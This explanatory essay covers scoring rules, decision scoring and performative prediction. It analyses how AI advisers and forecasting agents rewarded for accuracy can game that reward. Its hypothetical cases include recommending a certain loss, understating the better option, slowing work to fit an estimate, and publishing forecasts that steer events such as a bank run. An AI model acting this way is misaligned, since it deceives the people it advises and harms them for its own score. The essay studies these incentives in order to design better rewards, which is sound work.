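# Do accuracy rewards push AI agents toward predictable but worse outcomes?

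## Forecasts, scores and forecasters with influence

An accuracy reward is a payment, or a training signal for an AI system, that rises as a forecast comes closer to what happens. Accuracy rewards suit forecasters who can't affect the event they forecast. A meteorologist paid a bonus for accuracy can't change the weather, so she can earn the bonus only by forecasting better. A forecaster who can affect the event can also earn a higher reward by making the event easier to predict, whether or not anyone benefits. This matters for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools as well as answering questions.

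Suppose a firm asks an AI adviser which of two products to launch and how the launch will go. The adviser's reward depends only on how well its forecast matches the result, and the firm launches whichever product it recommends. The first product is certain to lose a little money. The second has four equally likely outcomes, ranging from a flop to a great hit, and any sensible owner would prefer it. Because nobody can tell which of the four will happen, even an excellent forecast for the second product earns a low score, while a forecast for the first will be exactly right. The adviser therefore earns more by recommending the first product, and the firm launches it and loses money.

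A firm with honest forecasts for both products would refuse. But the adviser can claim that the promising product would lose far more, and since the firm then never launches it, no result shows that the claim was false. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, analyses a case of this form in which the adviser is a human expert. It uses the economics term "principal" for the person or organisation that asks for the advice and bears the result.

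### How a score rewards honesty

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and the observed outcome into a score. The rule is proper if forecasters who cannot affect the outcome get the highest expected score by reporting their true beliefs. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a lower expected score.

One of the two standard examples is the Brier score: twice the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast. If the forecast gives probability $p_j$ to each outcome $j$, and outcome $i$ happens, then

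$$S = 2p_i - \sum_j p_j^2 .$$

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%. The squares of the two probabilities in an honest report, 0.49 and 0.09, add up to 0.58. The report scores 1.4 − 0.58 = 0.82 if it rains and 0.6 − 0.58 = 0.02 if it stays dry, which averages 0.58 when weighted by the forecaster's own beliefs. Exaggerating to 90% would score 0.98 if it rains and −0.62 if it stays dry, for an average of 0.50. Any other exaggeration or understatement would also average less than the honest report.

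The logarithmic score is simpler. It is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The honest 70% forecast scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if it rains and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it stays dry, and averages −0.61. The exaggerated forecast averages −0.76. This rule penalises misplaced confidence more heavily, and a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens scores minus infinity. Most modern AI is already trained with it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the logarithmic score is the negative of the loss that developers minimise when they train large language models to predict text.

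Under a proper scoring rule, honest reports about a given event get the best expected score, but a forecaster who can influence which event takes place may still gain by steering toward one where honest reports score higher. Under the Brier score, an honest forecaster can expect 1 for a sure thing, 0.58 for the 70% chance of rain and 0.5 for a coin toss. Oesterheld and Conitzer calculate that the expected score for an event with $m$ equally likely outcomes is $1/m$. In the launch example, the adviser can therefore expect 1 from the dud and 0.25 from the product that the firm ought to choose.

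### The assumption of no influence

The computer scientist John McCarthy developed an early version of this theory in a 1956 paper. He later recalled in a letter (McCarthy, 1981) that the paper imagined a client who pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he states and the weather that follows. The aim was to find payments that would lead the weatherman to state his real beliefs. The paper also stated a condition that most later work took for granted, that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event" (quoted in Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*).

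Weather forecasting meets the condition that the forecaster does not influence the outcome. An AI system can violate this condition in three ways: someone follows its advice, its forecast changes how people behave, or it acts on the world itself.

Advice breaks the condition because it influences which event occurs. If the principal always follows the recommendation, and only the chosen action produces a result, the scored result depends on what the adviser reported. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) identifies this as the point where ordinary proper scoring fails. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), an adviser scored with a logarithmic rule can then score better by misrepresenting the options so that the principal picks the one with the less variable outcome.

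A forecast can also affect events without recommending anything. Boeken and colleagues give the examples of drivers who may take another road after hearing that traffic will be heavy, and investors who may change their plans after a grim economic outlook. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues imagine a newspaper, read by a bank's depositors, whose AI predicts whether the bank will suffer a run. Researchers use the term "performative prediction" for forecasts that change the probability of the outcome they describe. Such a forecast can make the outcome more or less likely. A warning about the bank may cause the run, whereas a forecast of rising Covid-19 infections may prompt distancing and vaccination that keep infections down, making the forecast wrong.

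A forecaster who can affect the outcome can make a forecast come true even if nobody else sees it. For example, an agent that estimates a software job at ten days and then does the job itself can make its estimate accurate by taking ten days over work that needed six. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post by Scott Alexander, mentions more extreme cases, in which bettors on prediction markets (exchanges where people trade on future events) threatened journalists into covering up information that would have made the bettors lose. Alexander adds that such cases are rare.

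An adviser can only steer among options that the principal is willing to consider, and a public forecast affects outcomes only through people who believe it. When an agent acts directly, its tools and its supervisor's attention limit its influence, which makes this kind of influence the hardest of the three to bound in advance.

### Two projects and four kinds of pay

A small example helps compare rewards. A firm asks an agent which of two projects to run. The safe project is worth 100 for certain. The risky project is worth 50 or 160 with equal chance, which is 105 on average.

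Which project is better depends on the firm's attitude to risk. A risk-neutral firm cares only about the average, so it takes the risky project. A risk-averse firm would rather have 105 for certain than a risky project that averages 105, but whether it would also prefer the safe project's 100 depends on how risk-averse it is. If its satisfaction grows with the square root of the money, for instance, the risky project is worth about 97 to it, so it takes the safe one. The accuracy reward in this example therefore does harm only if the principal is risk-neutral or nearly so. That is a reasonable assumption for a large firm with many separate projects of this size, where good and bad luck mostly cancel, but not for someone staking their savings.

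An agent rewarded by the Brier score expects a score of 1 from the safe project and 0.5 from the risky one. Its preference for the safe project resembles risk aversion but doesn't depend on the payoffs. If the safe project were worth 0 instead of 100, no risk-averse person would choose it, because the risky project pays at least 50 even when it goes badly. The agent's expected scores would stay the same, because they depend on how spread out the probabilities are and not on the amounts of money.

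Firms have other ways to pay the people who make such choices. A share gives its holder a fixed fraction of the firm's value, so the holder gains when the value rises and loses when it falls. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price. It pays nothing while the share is below that price and gains one for one with the share above it. A bonus, in its simplest form, is a sum that the firm pays if some measured result reaches a target. All three depend on how much the firm earns or is worth, while an accuracy reward does not. Giving the adviser a share is one proposed remedy for the problem. McCarthy's letter already describes the best contract with the weatherman as one that sells him the business and adds a fair side bet on the weather.

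### Forecasting agents in 2026

For a long time this was mostly a puzzle about human experts and hypothetical machines. It is now a practical problem because developers train language models directly on forecasting scores and give the same models tools.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained an open model called GLM-4.5-Air by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the ones that earn more reward. The model searched for news articles, read them, ran calculations and then stated probabilities. Its reward was the Brier score, with a penalty for badly formatted output. The training questions covered 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, most of them at several dates before the outcome was known. On a set of later events, the share of questions on which the model's top answer was correct rose from 41.6% to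 50.5%. Its average Brier score, in the form given above, rose from 0.27 to 0.37, where spreading the probability evenly over all the answers would earn 0.23. (Forecasting papers usually print the Brier score as a penalty, equal to one minus these figures, so that lower is better.)

That training could not reward the model for interfering with events, because the events were already over and the model searched an archive that stopped at the date of each forecast. Ye and colleagues' mathematical justification for their training method assumes that the model's reports are independent of the outcome, given the evidence available to the model. This assumption would be false if a report could affect the outcome.

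Other developers train on events that have not happened yet. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent receives a batch of questions at eight in the evening, all due to resolve the next day. The agent searches the web and commits to its probabilities. At half past eight the following evening, the system looks up what happened, computes the rewards and updates the model. One sample question asks whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will fall between 84 and 85°F. No web search will change the temperature in Dallas, so the agent has almost no influence on the outcome here. However, the order of events is different from that in *AlphaBet*. The agent acts first, the outcome is settled afterwards, and the reward comes last, so the reward would also reinforce any action that helped the forecast come true. Under the same reward, an agent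 with an email account, a budget or write access to a company's code would face the full incentive to take such actions when forecasting events it could affect with those tools.

The way a reward is calculated can change which gambles a model takes, even when the model has no influence on the events it forecasts. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) compared training on the Brier score alone with training on the Brier score plus a point for each correct answer. Its hypothesis was that under the Brier score alone, a model with low confidence gains little from being right, so it has little incentive to explore. With the extra point, the model answered "Unknown" in only about 4% of samples and otherwise guessed, even on hard questions. Its accuracy improved and its Brier score was no worse.

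Influence also grows with skill, because people act on forecasts they trust. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, although the human forecasts date from 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to distinguish from luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

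Researchers have done less work on what happens once such forecasts are in use. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, places forecasters on a scale from models that only output a probability to agents that search the open web, call tools and delegate work. It lists feedback between deployed forecasts and the outcomes they predict among the problems that still need methods.

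Alexander expects businesses to ask AI forecasters how much a new line of products will make before they start it, which is a commercial version of the two-project choice. He also sees an advantage over prediction markets, where traders have their own money at stake. An AI isn't after the user's money, so the user need not treat it as an adversary. This is fair about money, but a model rewarded in training when its forecasts came true had another kind of stake in the outcomes during that training. Only experiments can settle whether any habit of steering outcomes persists afterward.

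## Why accuracy pay favours the action that is easiest to predict

Under any of the usual scoring rules, an honest forecaster expects a higher score when the outcome is more certain. A forecaster who also chooses the action therefore gets the highest expected score by choosing the one with the most certain outcome. This follows from the mathematics alone, but finding out how trained models behave requires experiments.

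### Why certainty raises the expected score

A forecaster who reports a 70% chance of rain every day, whatever she believes, earns a Brier score of 0.82 when it rains and 0.02 when it stays dry. If the true chance of rain is $q$, her expected score is $0.02 + 0.8q$, a straight line in $q$. Every other fixed report also gives a straight line. Under a proper rule, the honest report has the highest expected score at each $q$, so an honest forecaster's expected score is always the height of the highest line at that point. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is convex, meaning that it can only bend upward.

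For the Brier score, with probability $p_j$ for each outcome $j$, the honest expected score is

$$G(p) = \sum_j p_j^2 ,$$

and for the logarithmic score it is $\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, prove that, apart from technical exceptions, every proper rule has a convex expected score and every strictly proper rule has a strictly convex one, with no flat stretches. They also show how to build a proper rule from any bounded convex function. A designer can therefore choose the shape of the curve but can't get rid of it without also giving up the strict incentive for honesty.

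Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give a shorter proof, which is easy to put in terms of information. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two weather patterns will hold. A forecaster who knows the pattern could still submit the forecast she would have made without knowing it, so the knowledge can't lower her expected score. The average of her expected scores under the two patterns is therefore at least as high as the expected score for the blend of the two, which is the definition of convexity. (Waghmare and Ziegel write scores as penalties, so their curve bends the other way.)

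A convex curve is highest where some outcome is certain. If the rule is also symmetric, meaning that relabelling the outcomes doesn't change the score, the curve is lowest where all outcomes are equally likely. For example, a 70–30 chance and a 30–70 chance then have the same expected score, and their average, 50–50, can't have a higher one. The Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores are all symmetric. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities.

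| Chance of the likelier of two outcomes | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.71 |
| 70% | 0.58 | −0.61 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 0.82 | −0.33 | 0.91 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

### A certain loss with a perfect score

The launch example is a version of a more general case from Oesterheld and Conitzer, in which the best action leads to one of $m$ equally likely outcomes and another action leads to a bad outcome for certain. An honest forecast for the best action gives each outcome probability $1/m$, so whichever one happens, the Brier score is

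$$\frac{2}{m} - m \cdot \frac{1}{m^2} = \frac{1}{m} .$$

The bad action scores 1, so the expert recommends it whenever $m$ is greater than one, however bad it is.

Asking for a more detailed forecast strengthens the agent's incentive to choose the certain loss. If the firm asks for a forecast of revenue in four equally likely bands, the good product scores 0.25, but with a hundred equally likely bands it scores 0.01. The certain loss scores 1 in both cases. Under the logarithmic score, the good product's expected score with $m$ equally likely bands is $-\ln m$, which falls without limit as $m$ grows.

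Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a misapplication of the Brier score, because the same formula works well for facts that the recommendation can't change. For example, their principal also holds some private evidence and can safely use the Brier score to reward the expert for predicting it. Boeken and colleagues distinguish whether a score encourages correct forecasts from whether it rises and falls with the principal's own utility, two properties that earlier work had merged. The expert who recommends the certain loss forecasts it perfectly, so the Brier score has only the first property here.

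Because the scores ignore the amounts of money, the cost to the principal has no limit. In the two-project example, a risk-neutral firm loses 5 on average when the agent chooses the safe project. If both of the risky project's payoffs were ten times larger, the same choice would cost the firm 950 on average.

### Understating the better option

Asking for a forecast of every option wouldn't protect the firm, because the adviser can understate the better one, as in the launch example. *Joint Scoring Rules* repeats an example that the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm published in 2010. One action has a 50% chance of success and another has a 25% chance. The principal wants success and takes the action with the higher forecast. The adviser earns the logarithmic score on the action taken.

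If the adviser reports both chances honestly, the principal takes the first action and the adviser's expected score is ln 0.5 = −0.69. If the adviser instead reports a 20% chance for the first action and is honest about the second, the principal takes the second action and the adviser's expected score is 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56. The lie raises the adviser's expected score by 0.13 but halves the principal's chance of success, from 50% to 25%. The Brier score creates the same incentive, with an expected score of 0.625 for lying and 0.5 for honesty.

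Checking forecasts against results wouldn't expose this adviser, because the action taken had a forecast of 25% and, over many such cases, would succeed about 25% of the time. In Boeken and colleagues' terms, the adviser's report is "observationally correct", meaning it is right about every action that might be taken after the forecast is given. It is not "counterfactually correct", which would require it to be right about the actions that won't be taken.

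Othman and Sandholm also proved that if the principal always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee that an adviser who maximises expected score will forecast the best action honestly and see it chosen. With two outcomes, the adviser will always prefer the better action only if the expected score for an honest forecast rises with the chance of success all the way from 0% to 100%, but a symmetric rule gives the same expected score at 25% as at 75%.

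*Joint Scoring Rules* explains that symmetric rules are attractive because the principal doesn't have to work out how much each outcome is worth. A principal who knows which outcome is good can use an asymmetric rule instead. For a stated chance of success $p$, one such rule pays $2p - p^2$ after a success and $-p^2$ after a failure. An honest adviser then expects $p^2$, which always rises with $p$. In Othman and Sandholm's case, an honest adviser expects 0.25 and a lying one expects 0.06. This approach is harder with more than two outcomes, because the principal then has to value each one. Competition between forecasters is another way around the theorem.

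Independent grading doesn't remove the pull toward predictable actions, because a forecast of the certain loss would still get a perfect score. *Beyond Self-Resolution* designs payment systems in which no adviser can influence the evidence used to grade its own report, and it leaves that pull to other mechanisms.

### Certainty, spread and value

Whether an agent with an accuracy reward is cautious depends on the scoring rule, because an outcome can be predictable without being good, and even without having a low variance (the average squared distance from the mean). The next table compares the two projects with three others, using the Brier score and two penalties for forecasts of a number. With squared error, the agent states a single number and its penalty is the square of its miss. The best number to state is the mean, and the expected penalty is then the variance. With the continuous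 ranked probability score, which meteorologists often use, the agent states a whole distribution and gets partial credit for probability placed close to the number that occurs. If the forecast is honest, the expected penalty is half the average gap between two independent draws from that distribution.

| Project | Average value | Brier score (higher is better) | Squared error (lower is better) | Ranked probability penalty (lower is better) |
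|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for certain | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 or 160, equal chances | 105 | 0.5 | 3,025 | 27.5 |
| 104 or 106, equal chances | 105 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 for certain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 with 95% chance, otherwise a loss of 10,000 | −405 | 0.91 | about 4.8 million | 480 |

The Brier score treats a gamble between 104 and 106 the same as one between 50 and 160. Gneiting and Raftery describe such scores as "not sensitive to distance" because they give no credit for a near miss. A Brier reward therefore doesn't make an agent cautious. In the last row, the agent would take a 5% risk of ruin over a near-certain 105, because the riskier project usually turns out the same way.

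Squared error and the ranked probability score do penalise spread, so an agent rewarded with either would avoid the ruinous project, but it still wouldn't behave like a prudent owner. Under squared error, a result of 160 is penalised as much as a result of 50, because both are 55 away from the average. A project certain to be worth nothing gets a perfect score under all three rules. *Joint Scoring Rules* mentions the worst version of this problem, that a dead person is more predictable than a living one.

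How a question groups outcomes can also change the ranking. If the firm asks for revenue in bands of ten, such as 100 to 110, then 104 and 106 fall in the same band, and the Brier score for the 104-or-106 project rises from 0.5 to 1. The 50-or-160 project stays at 0.5. Sensible bands can thus bring the Brier score closer to a measure of spread, but the score still doesn't depend on the average value.

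Forecasters know a milder form of this problem. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of situations mix up how predictable the events were with how well the forecaster did. A mediocre forecaster in a place with steady weather may outscore an excellent one elsewhere. An agent that picks its own actions can make the events it forecasts more predictable, and so raise its raw score without becoming more skilled. Meteorologists often correct for differences in predictability with a skill score, which measures improvement over a reference forecast such as the local historical average. But skill scores are imperfect, because, as Gneiting and Raftery point out, they are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper.

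### Adding value to the reward

One fix is to reward the agent for value as well as accuracy. Suppose it earns $k$ points for each unit of value plus its Brier score. The safe project then earns $100k + 1$ points and the risky one earns $105k + 0.5$ on average. The agent chooses the risky project only if $5k$ is more than 0.5, so $k$ has to exceed 0.1.

A weight $k$ that works for this pair of projects can fail for another. If the risky project's good outcome were 152 instead of 160, its average would be 101 and $k$ would have to exceed 0.5. At 150.2, the average would be 100.1 and $k$ would have to exceed 5. For any fixed $k$, some pair of projects is close enough in value that the difference in predictability determines which one the agent chooses.

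Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the problem extends beyond the Brier score. A rule that always pays the expert most for recommending the best action can strictly reward honest forecasts of that action's expected value, but not of anything else about its outcome. To see why, suppose two actions have equal expected value and the rule pays more for recommending the more predictable one. If the other action becomes very slightly more valuable, it is the better choice, but the expert still earns more by recommending the more predictable one. This result underlies the case for paying advisers in shares.

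The mixed reward still limits the damage. An honest Brier score always lies between 0 and 1, so the agent always gains less than one point from predictability and gives up less than $1/k$ units of value to get it. The loss on any one choice stays below 5 when $k$ is 0.2 and below 0.1 when $k$ is 10. That would be good enough for many purposes. The logarithmic score sets no such limit unless the number of possible outcomes is limited, because the gap in score between a certain outcome and $m$ equally likely ones is $\ln m$.

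Boeken and colleagues reach a more hopeful-sounding result. They show that adding a "suitably scaled" strictly proper score to a utility-based one can make the combined score strictly proper, but this depends on the scaling. If the designer knows that the best action always beats the others by at least 2 units, for example, then any $k$ above 0.5 makes the agent choose correctly and still rewards an accurate forecast. The designer may realistically know this for a short list of known options, but is much less likely to know it for an agent that thinks up its own plans.

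A very large $k$ also has a drawback, because in practice training might then teach the agent little about forecasting. At $k = 10$, the risky project earns the agent either 500 or 1,600 points from value alone, while the quality of its forecast changes the total by about a point. The training process would have to detect that small difference among much larger ones caused by luck.

### When the bias does no harm

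The best action is often also the most certain one, and an accuracy reward then favours it. When each option either succeeds or fails, the expected score for an honest forecast under a symmetric, strictly proper rule depends only on how far the chance of success is from 50%, and it rises with that distance. If every option is more likely to succeed than to fail, the agent prefers the one most likely to succeed. Given a choice between a software fix that works 95% of the time and one that works 80% of the time, it expects Brier scores of 0.91 and 0.68, where higher is better, and picks the more reliable fix.

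When the chances of success are below 50%, the preference reverses and the agent favours the option less likely to succeed. Between research projects with a 30% and a 10% chance of success, it expects accuracy scores of 0.58 and 0.82, so it picks the project with a 90% chance of failing. It would even choose that project over one with a 60% chance of success, which has an expected score of 0.52. The harm should therefore be concentrated in long shots such as new drugs, start-ups and basic research, where even the best available option usually fails.

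Accuracy rewards don't distort the choice between equally uncertain options either. If two projects each have two equally likely results, their Brier scores are the same, so any positive weight on value leads the agent to choose the better project.

The bias is easy to miss in testing because the most reliable option on routine tasks is usually also the best one. On those tasks, an agent that chose purely for predictability would usually make the same choices as one that chose purely for value.

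## When the forecast itself changes the outcome

When people react to a published forecast, the forecast that scores best is usually one the forecaster doesn't believe. In the simplest case, this forecast pushes the event toward the outcome that was already more likely.

### Forecasts that come true after people hear them

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics could never make economic forecasts reliable, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in their survey, *Performative Prediction*, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in 1954 by showing that at least one forecast will come true even after publication, provided that the outcome responds to forecasts without sudden jumps. This can be shown on a graph with the published forecast on the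 horizontal axis and the resulting chance on the vertical axis, both from 0% to 100%. A forecast comes true wherever the two are equal, which is along the rising diagonal. If the outcome responds without jumps, its line is unbroken from the left edge to the right, so it must touch the diagonal at least once.

Suppose a website publishes the chance that a crowdfunding campaign will reach its target. On its merits the campaign has a 70% chance, but some people back it only if they expect it to succeed. Suppose also that the published figure has an influence of 0.3, meaning that it makes up 30% of the actual chance and the merits make up the other 70%. If the site publishes $p$, the actual chance is

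$$q = 0.3p + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.3p + 0.49 .$$

Publishing 50% leads to an actual chance of 64%, and publishing 90% leads to 76%. Only a forecast of 70% comes exactly true.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which brought this problem into machine learning, distinguishes two standards for such forecasts. A forecast is performatively stable if, given the outcomes it leads to, no other forecast would have scored better. It is performatively optimal if it scores best when each forecast is scored against the outcomes that forecast would lead to. For a single event and a strictly proper score, a stable forecast is the same as a self-fulfilling one, which matches the forecaster's beliefs after accounting for its effect on the event. In the example, 70% is stable but not optimal.

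Developers usually handle changing data by retraining on the latest results, which leads toward a stable forecast. A site that began by publishing 50% would observe 64%, publish 64%, observe 68.2%, and gradually approach 70%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the influence is weak enough and the training penalty has enough curvature. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable forecasts to echo chambers, because the forecaster sees no reason in the results to change. Another forecast might still score better by bringing about different results. They call this steering and distinguish it from learning, which means fitting the existing data better.

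### Accepting error to reduce uncertainty

Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, work out how much steering pays in a model like the crowdfunding example. The penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. (With two outcomes, the Brier score used earlier equals one minus twice this penalty.) If the forecast is $p$ and the actual chance is $q$, the expected penalty is

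$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q) .$$

The term $(p-q)^2$ is the forecast's error, and $q(1-q)$ is the event's own uncertainty, which is 0.25 for a coin toss and zero for a certain event. Any forecaster can reduce the error by being honest, but only one with influence over the event can also reduce the uncertainty, by moving the actual chance away from 50%.

| Published forecast | Actual chance | Error | Uncertainty | Expected penalty |
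|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 80% | 73% | 0.005 | 0.197 | 0.202 |
| 85% | 74.5% | 0.011 | 0.190 | 0.201 |
| 90% | 76% | 0.020 | 0.182 | 0.202 |
| 100% | 79% | 0.044 | 0.166 | 0.210 |

Substituting $q = 0.3p + 0.49$ into the formula gives an expected penalty of $0.4p^2 - 0.68p + 0.49$, which is lowest at $p = 0.85$. The forecaster therefore publishes 85%, and the campaign's actual chance rises to 74.5%. Perdomo and colleagues found the same kind of gap for a biased coin. With matching numbers, their stable forecast is $0.14/(1-0.3) = 0.20$ above one-half, and their optimal forecast is $0.14/(1-0.6) = 0.35$ above one-half.

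A small exaggeration adds little error because the error is squared. Raising the forecast from 70% to 71% adds 0.00005 of error and removes 0.0012 of uncertainty. The error grows faster as the exaggeration increases, and past 85% each further increase adds more error than it removes in uncertainty. Even so, a forecast of 100% scores exactly as well as the honest 70%.

The campaign's organisers may welcome the extra 4.5 points, but the same reward harms weaker campaigns. If a campaign has a 30% chance on its merits, the best-scoring forecast is 15%, which lowers its actual chance to 25.5%. The same bias against long shots appears when an agent chooses between research projects.

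The size of the exaggeration depends on the scoring rule. Under the stricter logarithmic score, the best-scoring forecast for the 70% campaign is about 79%, and the actual chance ends near 73%.

### Stronger influence, opposition and planning ahead

Exaggeration grows faster than influence. Under squared error, the best-scoring forecast for the 70% campaign is 72.5% when the influence is 0.1, 76.7% when it is 0.2, and 100% from 0.375 upward. Once the influence reaches 0.5, the forecaster scores best by publishing 100% for every campaign with a better than even chance on its merits and 0% for every campaign with a worse one. Nearly identical campaigns can then end up with very different chances. At an influence of 0.5, a 51% chance on the merits becomes 75.5%, and a 49% chance becomes 24.5%.

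People sometimes react against a forecast instead. If a navigation service announces that a road will probably stay clear, drivers switch to it and make it busier. Suppose the road's underlying chance of staying clear is 70%, and its actual chance $q$ gives 70% weight to that figure and 30% weight to the opposite of the forecast $p$, so that $q = 0.3(1-p) + 0.49$. A service that ignored its own influence would publish 70%, and the road would stay clear only 58% of the time. The self-fulfilling forecast is 60.8%. The best-scoring forecast is lower, at 58.75%, because understating the chance of a clear road keeps some drivers away and leaves it clear 61.4% of the time.

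The accuracy reward does little damage in this case. The forecast is off by less than 3 points, compared with 10.5 for the campaign. Tsoy and colleagues also show that a forecaster that ignores its own influence moves the outcome further from where it would otherwise have been than one that takes that influence into account.

Planning over many periods makes the exaggeration worse when people follow the forecast. Suppose a similar campaign runs every month, and a fifth of its underlying chance carries over from the month before because success builds a reputation. The forecaster values each month's score at 90% of the previous month's. Under Tsoy and colleagues' formulas, the forecaster ends up publishing about 92%, and the actual chance settles near 78%, whereas it would stay at 70% with honest forecasts. The forecaster accepts a larger error now because a higher chance this month also makes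 later months more predictable.

A delay in people's reactions keeps forecasts honest only if the forecaster ignores future scores. If this month's forecast can affect only next month's campaign, a forecaster that maximizes only this month's score will publish the honest figure. If it gives later months' scores the same weight as before, the forecast settles near 88% and the actual chance near 76%. When people react strongly against forecasts and the forecaster updates quickly, the best-scoring forecasts can swing between extremes, for example, sending traffic back and forth between two roads.

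These calculations assume that the forecaster knows how people will react. Tsoy and colleagues also simulated learners that had to discover how people react. One learner published extreme forecasts at random for the first four periods to see how the outcome responded, and its later forecasts soon came close to the theoretical values. The model is a simple one that uses yes-or-no events and a straight-line response to forecasts. A straight line approximates any smooth response fairly well when influence is weak, but the sudden jump to 0% or 100% at high influence may not occur in more realistic settings.

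### Whether a better scoring rule restores honesty

Oesterheld and colleagues count a forecast as honest if it is self-fulfilling, because people who hear it can then rely on the number. They prove that the best-scoring forecast has zero probability of being self-fulfilling when the response to forecasts is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions. This result leaves aside forecasts that rule out some outcome completely.

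This is because, as in the campaign example, a tiny departure from honesty adds almost no error and usually makes the outcome more certain. The exceptions are coincidences in which the self-fulfilling forecast falls exactly where the expected score is flat, which is 50% for the Brier score, or where the forecaster's influence is zero.

They also limit the error to at most the influence times the slope of the honest expected score, divided by its curvature. For the Brier score with two outcomes, this limit is the influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. The 85% forecast is 35 points from 50%, so with an influence of 0.3 the limit is 10.5 points, which is exactly its error. No forecast is more than 50 points from 50%, so an influence of 0.3 can never cause an error above 15 points.

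To see how large errors are with more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random response functions for events with five outcomes. They found the best-scoring forecast under the Brier score for 948 of them; the others took too long to compute. They measured error as the straight-line distance between the published probabilities and the actual ones. The average error was 0.100, roughly that of a forecast 7 percentage points too high for one outcome and 7 too low for another. The median was 0.076, and a quarter of the errors were above 0.138.

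Errors greater than 5–10% were common, but the simulated forecasters also had a strong influence on the outcome, averaging about 0.56 at the point where the outcome responded most to the forecast. The simulations do not measure how much influence real forecasts have.

For events with two outcomes, a designer who knows an upper limit on how much a forecast can influence the outcome can make the error as small as desired by choosing a scoring rule whose expected score has large curvature relative to its slope. An exponential curve has this property at every probability. If the expected score for an honest forecast is proportional to $e^{30p}$, the best-scoring forecast for the campaign is 71.4% and the actual chance is 70.4%, an error of one percentage point.

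The drawback is that this rule penalizes errors very unevenly. It penalizes a small misstatement about 150 times as heavily when the true chance is two-thirds as when it is one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may forecast much worse in the range where penalties are small. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this problem, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the designer demands smaller errors.

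With more than two outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. When the forecast has a weak influence on the outcome, the worst-case error under even the best rule is at least proportional to that influence. The designer must either reduce the influence or stop rewarding the forecaster for using it. One way to do the second is to use a training procedure that treats the outcome's probabilities as fixed while it adjusts the forecast. This leads to self-fulfilling forecasts, as ordinary retraining does in the campaign example.

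### Lost honesty and the steered world

Self-fulfilling forecasts can still be disastrous. For the newspaper that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, Oesterheld and colleagues suppose that a forecast of $p$ leads to an actual chance of

$$q = p - 1.5(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9) .$$

The self-fulfilling forecasts in this example are 10%, 60% and 90%. The Brier score is 0.82 at both 10% and 90%, so the newspaper's AI scores no better by choosing the calmer forecast. If it can also publish forecasts that aren't self-fulfilling, it maximises its expected Brier score by announcing that a run is certain. A run then happens 94.6% of the time, and the expected score is 0.89. The best forecast under the logarithmic score is also high, at about 97%.

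The exponential rule keeps forecasts close to honest, but it would still favour either the highest or the lowest self-fulfilling chance of a run, depending on how the designer sets it up. A designer who knows that runs are bad can make it favour the lowest. Like the asymmetric rules for advisers, this works only if someone has already decided which outcome is good.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, argues that honesty is the wrong target. A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match how often events happen, so that events it forecasts at 70% happen 70% of the time. Perdomo proves that an algorithm that can randomise can always find approximately calibrated forecasts efficiently, even if a small change in the forecast makes people's responses jump. But these forecasts can be the least accurate available.

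In Perdomo's example, the actual chance of the event is always one percentage point away from the forecast, in the direction of 50%. A calibrated forecaster switches at random between 50% and a figure just above it, which gives an expected squared error of about 0.25. Announcing 0% or 100% would reduce that error to 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor "needs to actively steer the data".

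That conclusion is right if the only goal is a low squared error. However, 0% and 100% score equally well in the example, so the reward does not favor making the event almost impossible over making it almost certain. If the event is a bank run, that choice matters most. Perdomo notes that a designer could instead reward the forecaster for bringing about a particular outcome. The case for steering is then much stronger, because a person has chosen the direction.

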